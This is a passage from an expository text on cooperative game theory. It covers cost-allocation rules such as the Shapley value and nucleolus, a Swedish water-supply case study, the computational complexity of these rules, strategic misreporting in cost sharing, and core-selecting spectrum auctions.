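3. The towns pay the remaining 150 in proportion to these amounts, which adds 66.7 to A's bill, 50 to B's and 33.3 to C's.

The towns pay 146.7, 160 and 173.3, so they save 53.3, 40 and 26.7. These savings match the tau value because a town's remaining benefit equals the amount it adds to the total savings, which is the ceiling the tau value uses. Tijs and Driessen (1986), in *Game Theory and Cost Allocation Problems*, proposed a method based on the tau value and showed that it agrees with the Tennessee Valley Authority's methods from the 1930s for large classes of problems.

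The method is also linked to a later concept, the propensity to disrupt, which appears in *Game theory and the Tennessee Valley Authority* (Heaney and Straffin, 1981). A player's propensity to disrupt is the amount the other players would lose if that player left, divided by the amount the player would lose. If A left, B and C would together lose 66.7 and A would lose 53.3, a ratio of 1.25. B and C each have the same ratio, so under this method each town can do the same damage to the others for every unit it gives up. This is a better reason to accept the method than the formula itself, at least for people who think bargaining power should be balanced.

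According to Young and colleagues, J. S. Ransmeier's 1942 study of the authority held that no participant or group of participants should pay more than the cost of going alone. This is the core condition, stated 17 years before Gillies brought the core into game theory. The separable-cost method does not guarantee it for groups, however, because it accounts only for what happens when one participant is missing.

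### Seven bills for the same water

Young and colleagues' study of southern Sweden shows how much money can depend on the choice of rule. Several municipalities there had formed a company to plan the region's water supply, and its main project was an 80-kilometre tunnel from a lake. The municipalities shared costs by population, but the tunnel became much more expensive than expected and demand grew more slowly, which raised doubts about this arrangement.

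The tunnel would not deliver water until the late 1980s, so Young and colleagues modelled a conventional system to meet the demand forecast for 1980. The bills they calculated are illustrations, not amounts that anyone paid. The study treated the 18 municipalities as six groups because 18 separate players could form 262,143 coalitions, too many to cost. This table names each group after its main town or towns and gives the bills in millions of kronor:

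| Group | Going alone | Population | Separable costs | Shapley value | Nucleolus | Per capita nucleolus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ängelholm | 21.95 | 10.13 | 19.54 | 20.01 | 20.35 | 20.03 |
| Helsingborg | 17.08 | 21.00 | 13.28 | 10.71 | 12.06 | 12.52 |
| Kävlinge and Lomma | 10.91 | 3.19 | 5.62 | 6.61 | 5.00 | 3.94 |
| Lund | 15.88 | 8.22 | 10.90 | 10.37 | 8.61 | 9.07 |
| Malmö | 20.81 | 34.22 | 16.66 | 16.94 | 18.32 | 18.54 |
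| Trelleborg | 21.98 | 7.07 | 17.82 | 19.18 | 19.49 | 19.71 |
| Total | 108.61 | 83.82 | 83.82 | 83.82 | 83.82 | 83.82 |

Under division by population, Malmö would pay 13.41 million more than if it built alone, and Helsingborg 3.92 million more. Ängelholm would pay 10.13 million, although including it adds 17.36 million to the total cost. Division by water demand, the sixth method, is less extreme but still charges Malmö 28.48 million.

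The two overcharged groups have large populations, but they own the existing lake supplies, which makes them cheap to serve and useful to their neighbours. A rule based on population ignores this, and it also ignores how far Ängelholm and Trelleborg are from the lakes. Helsingborg benefits most under the Shapley value because its lake system has more spare capacity than Malmö's and so reduces its partners' costs more.

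The rules from game theory differ much less from one another. If we include the proportional nucleolus, the seventh method, the largest difference for any group is 3.09 million, for Kävlinge and Lomma. For Malmö, the choice between population and the Shapley value makes a difference of 17.28 million. The municipalities would therefore settle most of the dispute by deciding whether the cost of going alone should count at all.

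The remaining differences still affect stability. The Shapley value overcharges Helsingborg, Lund, and Kävlinge with Lomma, three groups that could together supply themselves for 27.26 million. The separable-cost method charges them 29.80 million, and they would pay 31.48 million if all six groups shared the savings equally. The mixture that fits the judges in the quiz experiment, with 37% on the Shapley value, would charge them about 30.1 million, roughly 10% more than supplying themselves would cost. A division that many people consider fair could therefore be hard to sustain in a project like this.

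### Who pays for an overrun?

An overrun of 4 million on the full project would change the bills by these amounts, in millions of kronor:

| Group | Population | Separable costs | Shapley value and per capita nucleolus | Nucleolus | Proportional nucleolus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ängelholm | +0.48 | +1.88 | +0.67 | +0.41 | +0.25 |
| Helsingborg | +1.00 | +0.91 | +0.67 | +1.19 | +0.74 |
| Kävlinge and Lomma | +0.16 | −0.16 | +0.67 | −0.49 | +1.20 |
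| Lund | +0.40 | +0.07 | +0.67 | +1.19 | +1.17 |
| Malmö | +1.64 | +0.65 | +0.67 | +0.84 | +0.32 |
| Trelleborg | +0.33 | +0.65 | +0.67 | +0.84 | +0.32 |

Under the separable-cost method, Kävlinge and Lomma would pay less after the overrun because it raises each group's separable cost, the extra cost of including that group, by the full 4 million. The six separable costs rise by 24 million in total, so the joint cost left to divide falls from 22.44 to 2.44 million. Kävlinge and Lomma's share of the joint cost falls from 4.79 to 0.64 million, which more than offsets the 4 million rise in their separable cost. Ängelholm's share was only a little over 2 million, so it has much less to gain from the fall.

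The methods that avoid this problem still give different divisions. Under the proportional nucleolus, Kävlinge and Lomma, which save the most from the project, pay almost five times as much of the overrun as Ängelholm. Young and colleagues considered this rule promising but concluded that no single method was best.

Researchers also turned the case into a bargaining game, which they describe in *A Gaming Experiment on Cost Allocation in Water Resources Development*. Swedish water planners played it in November 1979. *Cost Allocation in Water Resources* reports that young scientists at an international research institute in Austria later played it three times and reached a core division each time. This suggests that people can negotiate a stable division if they have reliable figures for each coalition's costs.

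The real municipalities did not have such figures for the tunnel. Estimates of future demand and the cost of local alternatives were uncertain, and each municipality had a reason to dispute them. Young and colleagues were not surprised that the municipalities chose to share the cost by population, which anyone could check. The choice is weak evidence that they thought this rule fairer than the Shapley value or the nucleolus, because to use either of those they would first have had to agree on the cost of dozens of projects that nobody intended to build.

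## Computing the rules and manipulating them

The three-town game has only seven worths, so we can apply every rule to it by hand. A game with 30 players has 2³⁰ − 1 worths, more than a billion. To use these rules in a large project, we need a way to avoid examining every coalition. We also need reliable worths, but these often come from the players, who may gain by misreporting them.

### How hard are the rules to compute?

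Large games usually have a compact description. For example, a map of a network is enough to work out what each group of its owners can earn. A method runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the description. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would also give one for every problem in a large family that includes finding the shortest route through many cities. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for any problem in that family.

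Maggiorano, Sosso and Stauffer (2025) explain in *Faster Algorithms for the Least-Core value and the Nucleolus in Convex Games* that computing the nucleolus is NP-hard in general. The linear programs that define it have a constraint for almost every coalition.

The Shapley value is also hard to compute in general. In a voting game where a coalition wins if its members' votes reach a quota, a player's Shapley value is the share of joining orders in which that player's votes first bring the total to the quota. Calculating it exactly means counting those orders, and counting problems of this kind are at least as hard as the family of problems above.

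The Shapley value is easy to compute when all the gains come from pairs of players, because it splits each pair's Harsanyi dividend equally between the two members. With 30 players there are 435 pairs, and a player's Shapley value is half the sum of the 29 dividends from pairs that include them.

### Estimating the Shapley value by sampling

The Shapley value is an average over the orders in which players can join, so we can estimate it by drawing orders at random and averaging each player's contributions. Irwin Mann and Lloyd Shapley did this in 1960 to estimate the voting power of US states in the electoral college.

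In the three-town game, A's contribution averages 55, with a standard deviation of about 50. The estimate of A's value is typically off by about 5 after 100 random orders and by about 0.5 after 10,000. Each additional decimal place of accuracy requires a hundred times as many orders.

The number of players matters much less. Suppose there are 30 players whose contributions always lie between 0 and 120, and we want every estimate to be within 1 of the true value with 95% probability. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, about 51,000 orders are enough. Each order uses 30 worths, so the calculation uses about 1.5 million worths instead of a billion. Using fewer worths also helps when each one takes a lot of work to find, as in the Swedish water project.

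Estimates from sampled orders add up to exactly v(N), because the contributions in each order do. In a convex game, every order also gives a core division, so the average of any sample is in the core. In other games, a small sampling error can move the estimate out of the core. Sampling works badly for a player who contributes a large amount in very few orders, because the sample may miss all of those orders.

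The same sampling shortcut does not work for the nucleolus. Leaving a few coalitions out of an average changes it very little, but the nucleolus depends on the coalitions with the largest complaints, and a random sample could easily omit them.

### An algorithm for convex games

We can avoid listing every constraint if we can quickly find the coalition with the largest complaint at any proposed division. If that coalition's constraint holds, all the others do too, and if it fails, we know which constraint to correct. Fast methods for finding this coalition exist for convex games, and Ulrich Faigle and colleagues used them in 2001 to compute the nucleolus in polynomial time. Their algorithm relies on the ellipsoid method, which encloses the solution in a series of shrinking ellipsoids. Meinhardt points out that this method is slow in practice and that its rounding errors can accumulate until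 it fails.

Maggiorano and colleagues use Davis–Maschler consistency instead. Their algorithm finds the smallest possible value of the largest complaint and a coalition that has this complaint throughout the least core. This determines the coalition's total payment at the nucleolus. The algorithm then constructs one reduced game for the coalition and another for the remaining players, and repeats the process on each until every game has one player.

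In the three-town game, the first step fixes C's payment at 30, and the reduced game for A and B then gives them 45 each.

Maggiorano and colleagues also found a mistake in an influential unpublished manuscript that claimed a similar algorithm. The manuscript assumed that a remaining player needs to consider only hiring all the departed players or none of them. In their counterexample, the coalitions {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {2, 3, 4} can each earn 3, {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 4} can each earn 6, and all four players together can earn 10. Every other coalition earns nothing.

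The nucleolus is (2.5, 3.5, 2, 2). Suppose players 3 and 4 leave with 2 each. Player 2 could hire player 3 for 2, earn 3 and keep 1, but would lose money by hiring both. The shortcut doesn't account for this option, so it splits the remaining 6 equally, although player 2 should get 1 more than player 1. The corrected algorithm searches for the best combination of departed groups, and convexity makes this search fast too.

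### A dispute over the algorithm

Meinhardt argues that the new algorithm cannot compute the nucleolus. The core is also consistent in the Davis–Maschler sense, so in Meinhardt's view the algorithm might end at some other division in the least core. To show this, Meinhardt takes the division (2, 4, 2, 2) from the same four-player game and removes player 1 with a payment of 2. The nucleolus of the remaining game is (4, 2, 2), which does not match the nucleolus of the original game.

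This objection appears to be mistaken. The algorithm separates only coalitions whose total payment is the same throughout the least core, and since the least core contains the nucleolus, that total is correct at the nucleolus too. Player 1's payment varies from 2 to 3 across the least core, so the algorithm would not remove player 1 at this stage with an arbitrary payment from that range.

Meinhardt's doubts about practical use are more convincing. The new algorithm's worst-case bound grows roughly as n¹⁸ evaluations of the worths, with the best combinatorial method that Maggiorano and colleagues cite for its internal searches. With 30 players, that is about 4 × 10²⁶ evaluations, far more than the 2³⁰ coalitions. The bound falls below the number of coalitions, 2ⁿ, only at about 125 players, or at 44 under Meinhardt's more generous estimate of the running time. Worst-case bounds are often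 very pessimistic, but polynomial time alone does not make an algorithm useful for a project with a few dozen participants.

Meinhardt's own method searches for a division that balances every pair of players. For players i and j, the largest complaint among coalitions that contain i but not j must equal the largest among those that contain j but not i. In a convex game, only the nucleolus has this property. A game with 30 players has 435 such conditions. Meinhardt reports that the method usually finishes in about n + 1 rounds, but its polynomial running time depends on a fast way to find each pair's largest complaints.

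### Flow, packing and transversal games

Networks often provide the structure that makes these searches fast. In a flow game, players own links in a network, and a coalition earns the amount it can send from a source to a destination. Lu, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Flow Games with Public Arcs*, study networks with some public links, which any coalition can use. If every link can carry one unit, their algorithm computes the nucleolus in polynomial time, whether or not the core is empty. A 2006 algorithm by Potters and colleagues worked only when the core was nonempty.

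For these games, we can find the coalition with the largest complaint by solving a routing problem. We treat each private owner's payment as a toll for using the owner's link, and earn 1 for every unit delivered. The owners of the links on the most profitable set of routes have the most to gain by leaving together. This is a minimum-cost flow problem, which can be solved quickly.

The core also has a simple form. Suppose goods travel from a mine to a town and then to a port, with two separately owned links in each stage. The four owners can earn 2 together. The core runs from a division where the first-stage owners get 1 each to one where the second-stage owners get 1 each. The nucleolus gives each owner 0.5. If the second-stage links are public, the first-stage owners get 1 each. In general, the core is nonempty if and only if some minimum cut, the network's narrowest bottleneck, contains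 no public links.

In a matroid packing game, players own components, and a coalition earns 1 for each complete set it can assemble without using any component twice. A matroid is a mathematical structure with strict rules about which components can replace one another. For example, the components could be network links between towns, and a complete set would be a group of links that connects all the towns without a loop.

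*Matroid Packing Games* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses these replacements to reduce the number of constraints. Suppose one of the complete sets that the whole group assembles would stay complete if component v replaced component u. In the core, the owners of the original set receive exactly 1 and the owners of the new set must receive at least 1, so the owner of v must receive at least as much as the owner of u. With 30 players there are at most 870 such comparisons, and they replace constraints for a vast number of coalitions. The paper also handles games with an empty core.

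In *S–T* transversal games, a coalition earns 1 for each separate network that gives every supplier a route to a customer and every customer a route to a supplier. *The Core and the Nucleolus of S-T Transversal Games* (Liu, Xiao and Fang, 2026) gives polynomial-time methods for testing whether the core is empty and whether a division belongs to it. Its algorithm for the nucleolus requires a nonempty core.

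The difficulty of computing the nucleolus therefore depends heavily on the type of game:

| Type of game | Computing the nucleolus |
|---|---|
| Convex games | Polynomial time |
| Assignment markets | Polynomial time |
| Flow games in which every link can carry one unit | Polynomial time |
| Flow games with unequal capacities | NP-hard |
| Matroid packing games | Polynomial time |
| *S–T* transversal games | Polynomial time if the core is nonempty |
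| Sharing the cost of the cheapest network that connects everyone to a supplier | NP-hard |
| Voting games with weights and a quota | NP-hard |

### Hiding flexibility to pay less

A fast algorithm is of limited use if the players supply false data. *Cost Sharing with Hidden Time Flexibility* (Pourpouneh and Rajabighamchi, 2026) models customers who tell an operator when they can accept a service. Each service date has a fixed cost, and customers with overlapping time windows can share a date. Customers can hide some of their flexibility by reporting a narrower window, but they cannot safely report a wider one because the operator might serve them at a time that does not suit them.

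In one of the paper's examples, five firms send small loads to a port, and each truck costs 100:

| Firm | True window | Payment | Reported window | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 2 | 100 | 0 to 0.5 | 100 |
| 2 | 1 to 4 | 0 | 1 to 4 | 100 |
| 3 | 3 to 7 | 100 | 3.5 to 6.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 to 9 | 0 | 6 to 9 | 100 |
| 5 | 8 to 11 | 100 | 10 to 11 | 100 |
| Total | | 300 | | 400 |

Each set of payments is the only core division for the windows shown. By hiding their flexibility, firms 1, 3 and 5 reduce their combined payment from 300 to 200, although the operator now needs a fourth truck. Firm 3 receives the whole saving, so it would have to compensate the other two for their help.

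The nucleolus can reward this behaviour with only three firms. Suppose their windows are 0 to 2, 1 to 4 and 3 to 5. Firms 1 and 3 then report 0 to 0.5 and 3.5 to 5, so firm 2 no longer appears able to share a truck with firm 1:

| Rule | Payments with true windows | Payments with reported windows |
|---|---|---|
| Nucleolus | 100, 0, 100 | 100, 50, 50 |
| Shapley value | 83.3, 33.3, 83.3 | 100, 50, 50 |

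Firms 1 and 3 together save 50 under the nucleolus and 16.7 under the Shapley value. The Shapley value's original division is also outside the core, because firms 1 and 2 together pay 116.7 when they could share a truck for 100.

With three firms, a core rule can remove the incentive to misreport. When firm 1 needs its own truck and the other two can share one, the rule charges the shared truck to whichever of those two has the window farther from firm 1's. Here that is firm 3, so the firms still pay 100, 0 and 100 after the false reports.

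With four or more customers, no core rule can prevent every group from gaining in this way. Suppose the reports show that customers 2 and 3 can share a date, while customers 1 and 4 each need their own. Every core division charges customers 1 and 4 in full and divides the cost of the third date between customers 2 and 3. Two different situations could lie behind these reports:

1. Customer 3 could also share a date with customer 4. With the true windows, the only core division charges customers 1, 2 and 4 in full. If customers 2 and 4 have narrowed their windows, they gain unless the rule now charges customer 2 for the whole shared date.
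2. Customer 2 could also share a date with customer 1. The only core division then charges customers 1, 3 and 4 in full. If customers 1 and 3 have narrowed their windows, they gain unless the rule charges customer 3 for the whole shared date.

The operator sees the same reports in both cases and cannot charge both customers for the whole date. The problem remains even if each customer hides only a tiny part of their window, and it grows with the number of customers. With 40 customers, under any core rule, some group can reduce its combined payment by roughly the cost of five dates or more.

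Preventing misreports by individuals is much easier. The operator can serve the customer whose window ends first, at the end of that window, and charge them the full cost. The operator also serves everyone else available at that time for free, then repeats the process with the remaining customers. This rule always gives a core division, and no customer acting alone can pay less by narrowing their window. However, the rule is hard to call fair, because customers served on the same date can pay completely different amounts.

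A core rule can also prevent group manipulation with up to five customers if the operator can check one end of every window, such as the delivery deadline. If everyone has the same verified deadline, splitting the cost equally prevents it for any number of customers, since one date can serve them all.

### Shifting credit within a group

The Shapley value resists one kind of group manipulation. *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value* considers groups that misreport which of their members deserve credit for the group's worth, without changing that worth or what outsiders contribute. A rule is reallocation-proof if a group can never increase its total payment this way.

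For example, suppose A and C claim that A could save 30 by itself. A and C together would still save 30 and all three towns would still save 120, but A and B would now appear able to save 90. B would still contribute nothing alone or with C, 60 with A, and 90 with both.

| Rule | Original division | After the claim | Gain for A and C together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 55, 40, 25 | 70, 40, 10 | 0 |
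| Nucleolus | 45, 45, 30 | 67.5, 37.5, 15 | 7.5 |

Under the nucleolus, A gains 22.5 and can compensate C for losing 15. Under the Shapley value, A's gain equals C's loss because B's payment depends only on B's own contributions.

The paper proves that, except in games with two players, the Shapley value is the only rule that is efficient, symmetric and reallocation-proof, gives null players nothing, and never rewards a coalition as a whole for reducing its own worth. The nucleolus satisfies all these conditions except reallocation-proofness. The result replaces additivity with a condition with a clearer practical purpose. This condition also helps statisticians who use the Shapley value to divide a model's prediction among its input variables, because it stops an analyst from inflating the importance of a group of variables by shifting credit within the group.

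The Shapley value does not protect against manipulations that change an outsider's contribution. In the example with three firms, hiding flexibility does this by making firm 2 more expensive to add to firm 1. If we also want to rule out manipulations that affect outsiders' contributions to parts of the group, the only efficient and symmetric rule left is the equal split, which ignores contributions altogether.

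### Auctions with core payments

Auctions are the best-known case in which players' reports determine the worths. Suppose a seller auctions two radio licences, one for the north and one for the south. Bidder 1 offers 6 for the northern licence, bidder 2 offers 6 for the southern one, and bidder 3 offers 10 for both. Bidders 1 and 2 should win, because their offers total 12.

The Vickrey auction charges each winner the amount by which their presence reduces the value the other bidders get. Without bidder 1, bidder 3 would win licences worth 10. With bidder 1, the others get only bidder 2's licence, worth 6. Bidder 1 therefore pays 4, and so does bidder 2. A bidder's own offer affects whether they win but not the price they pay, so they have no reason to misreport.

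However, these payments total only 8, and bidder 3 offered 10, so the seller and bidder 3 could both gain by agreeing on a price of 9. The Vickrey payments therefore lie outside the core if we treat the seller as a player. In the core, bidders 1 and 2 together pay at least 10, and each pays between 4 and 6.

Day and Milgrom (2007), in *Core-Selecting Package Auctions*, give an example in which the problem is worse. Two identical items are for sale. One bidder offers 10 for the pair, and two others each offer 10 for a single item. The two single-item bidders win and pay nothing. The seller could raise revenue to 10 by disqualifying one of them. If the two winners are one company, it has reduced its price from 10 to zero by pretending to be two bidders.

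Day and Milgrom prove that core payments are necessary and sufficient to prevent this last trick. Suppose a group of bidders S is really one company. As a single bidder in a Vickrey auction, the company would earn the amount it adds to the total, v(N) − v(N∖S). The trick fails if the members of S together never earn more than this. Equivalently, everyone else must receive at least v(N∖S), which is the core condition for N∖S.

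### Choosing the core payment

The lowest total payment in the core is 10, but the winners could divide it in any way from (4, 6) to (6, 4). Day and Milgrom show that the most a bidder can gain by misreporting is the difference between their payment and their Vickrey payment. For each of these divisions, the differences add up to 10 − 8 = 2. Minimising revenue therefore minimises the total incentive to misreport, but it does not determine how to divide the payment.

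*Quadratic Core-Selecting Payment Rules for Combinatorial Auctions* (Day and Cramton, 2012) describes a rule that several European spectrum auctions have used. It selects the core payments closest to a reference point, usually the Vickrey payments, by minimising the sum of squared differences. Here it gives (5, 5). The nucleolus would charge each winner 5.33, because it treats the seller as another player and gives them part of the surplus.

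Bidders can still gain by offering less. If bidder 1 offers 5 instead of 6, bidder 1's Vickrey payment remains 4 but bidder 2's rises to 5. The nearest core payments are now 4.5 and 5.5, so bidder 1 pays 0.5 less and bidder 2 pays 0.5 more. Each winner would like the other to cover more of the 10 needed to beat bidder 3. If both offer 4.9 each, bidder 3 wins, although the licences are worth 2 more to bidders 1 and 2 together.

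The choice of core point affects this incentive. *Understanding the Relationship Between Core Constraints and Core-Selecting Payment Rules* (2022) also studies payments in proportion to the bids. Aytek Erdil and Paul Klemperer proposed reference points other than the Vickrey payments, and one such rule selects the minimum-revenue point closest to zero. The table shows what bidders 1 and 2 pay when bidder 2 offers 6:

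| Rule | Bidder 1 offers 6 | Bidder 1 offers 5 | Bidder 1 offers 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest to Vickrey | 5, 5 | 4.5, 5.5 | 4.25, 5.75 |
| In proportion to bids | 5, 5 | 4.55, 5.45 | 4.29, 5.71 |
| Nearest to zero | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 4.5, 5.5 |

Under the last rule, bidder 1 gains nothing by reducing the offer from 6 to 5. Larger reductions still benefit bidder 1 but carry a greater risk of losing to bidder 3.

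A bidder can sometimes also gain by offering more than the licences are worth to it. *Non-decreasing Payment Rules for Combinatorial Auctions* (2022) gives examples in which a bidder raises an offer and pays less under the nearest-Vickrey rule. In one, the payment falls from about 3.08 to 3. The higher offer can reduce another winner's Vickrey payment, which moves the nearest core point in the bidder's favour.

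If the auctioneer knows nothing about the bidders, no choice of core point removes the problem entirely. Earlier researchers proved that a core auction can make truthful bidding optimal only if the Vickrey payments are already in the core, as Prasad, Balcan and Sandholm (2025) explain in *Weakest Bidder Types and New Core-Selecting Combinatorial Auctions*. Prasad and colleagues show that prior information can change this. Suppose the auctioneer knows that bidders 1 and 2 each value their licence at 5 or more. The auctioneer can then calculate each winner's payment by comparing the result with what would happen if that bidder had the lowest possible value, instead of being absent. If bidder 1's value were 5, the licences would be worth 11 in total, and subtracting bidder 2's 6 leaves a payment of 5. Bidder 2 also pays 5, so the payments are in the core, and neither bidder can pay less by offering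 less.

### Experience and later findings

Despite their imperfect incentives, core-selecting auctions have become popular for selling spectrum. Prasad and colleagues list nine countries that have used them, including Australia, Canada, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and the auctions have raised many billions of dollars. They also describe the US incentive auction that ended in 2017, which used Vickrey payments. Some winners paid nothing for certain packages even though losing bidders had made competitive offers. A core rule might have avoided this, but it would have complicated other stages of the auction.

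A regulator may value core payments even if bidders misreport, because under such payments no group of losers can show from its own bids that it offered the seller a better deal. However, payments that are in the core computed from the bids may be outside the core computed from the bidders' true values. Prasad and colleagues report that Jacob Goeree and Yuanchuan Lien found equilibria in which these payments were further from the true core than Vickrey payments. Lawrence Ausubel and Oleg Baranov found the opposite under different conditions.

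Lamy (2010), in *Core-selecting package auctions*, also corrected Day and Milgrom's claim that minimising revenue within the core ensures that an additional bid never reduces the seller's revenue. The claim holds with two goods but can fail with three or more, so a seller may still gain by disqualifying a bidder in some auctions.

Other rules for choosing from the core seem to work better than the nearest-Vickrey rule. *Designing Core-Selecting Payment Rules* reports a computer search that tested 366 rules in 31 settings, calculating how strategic bidders would respond to each. The search found rules that improved on the nearest-Vickrey rule in efficiency, incentives and revenue.
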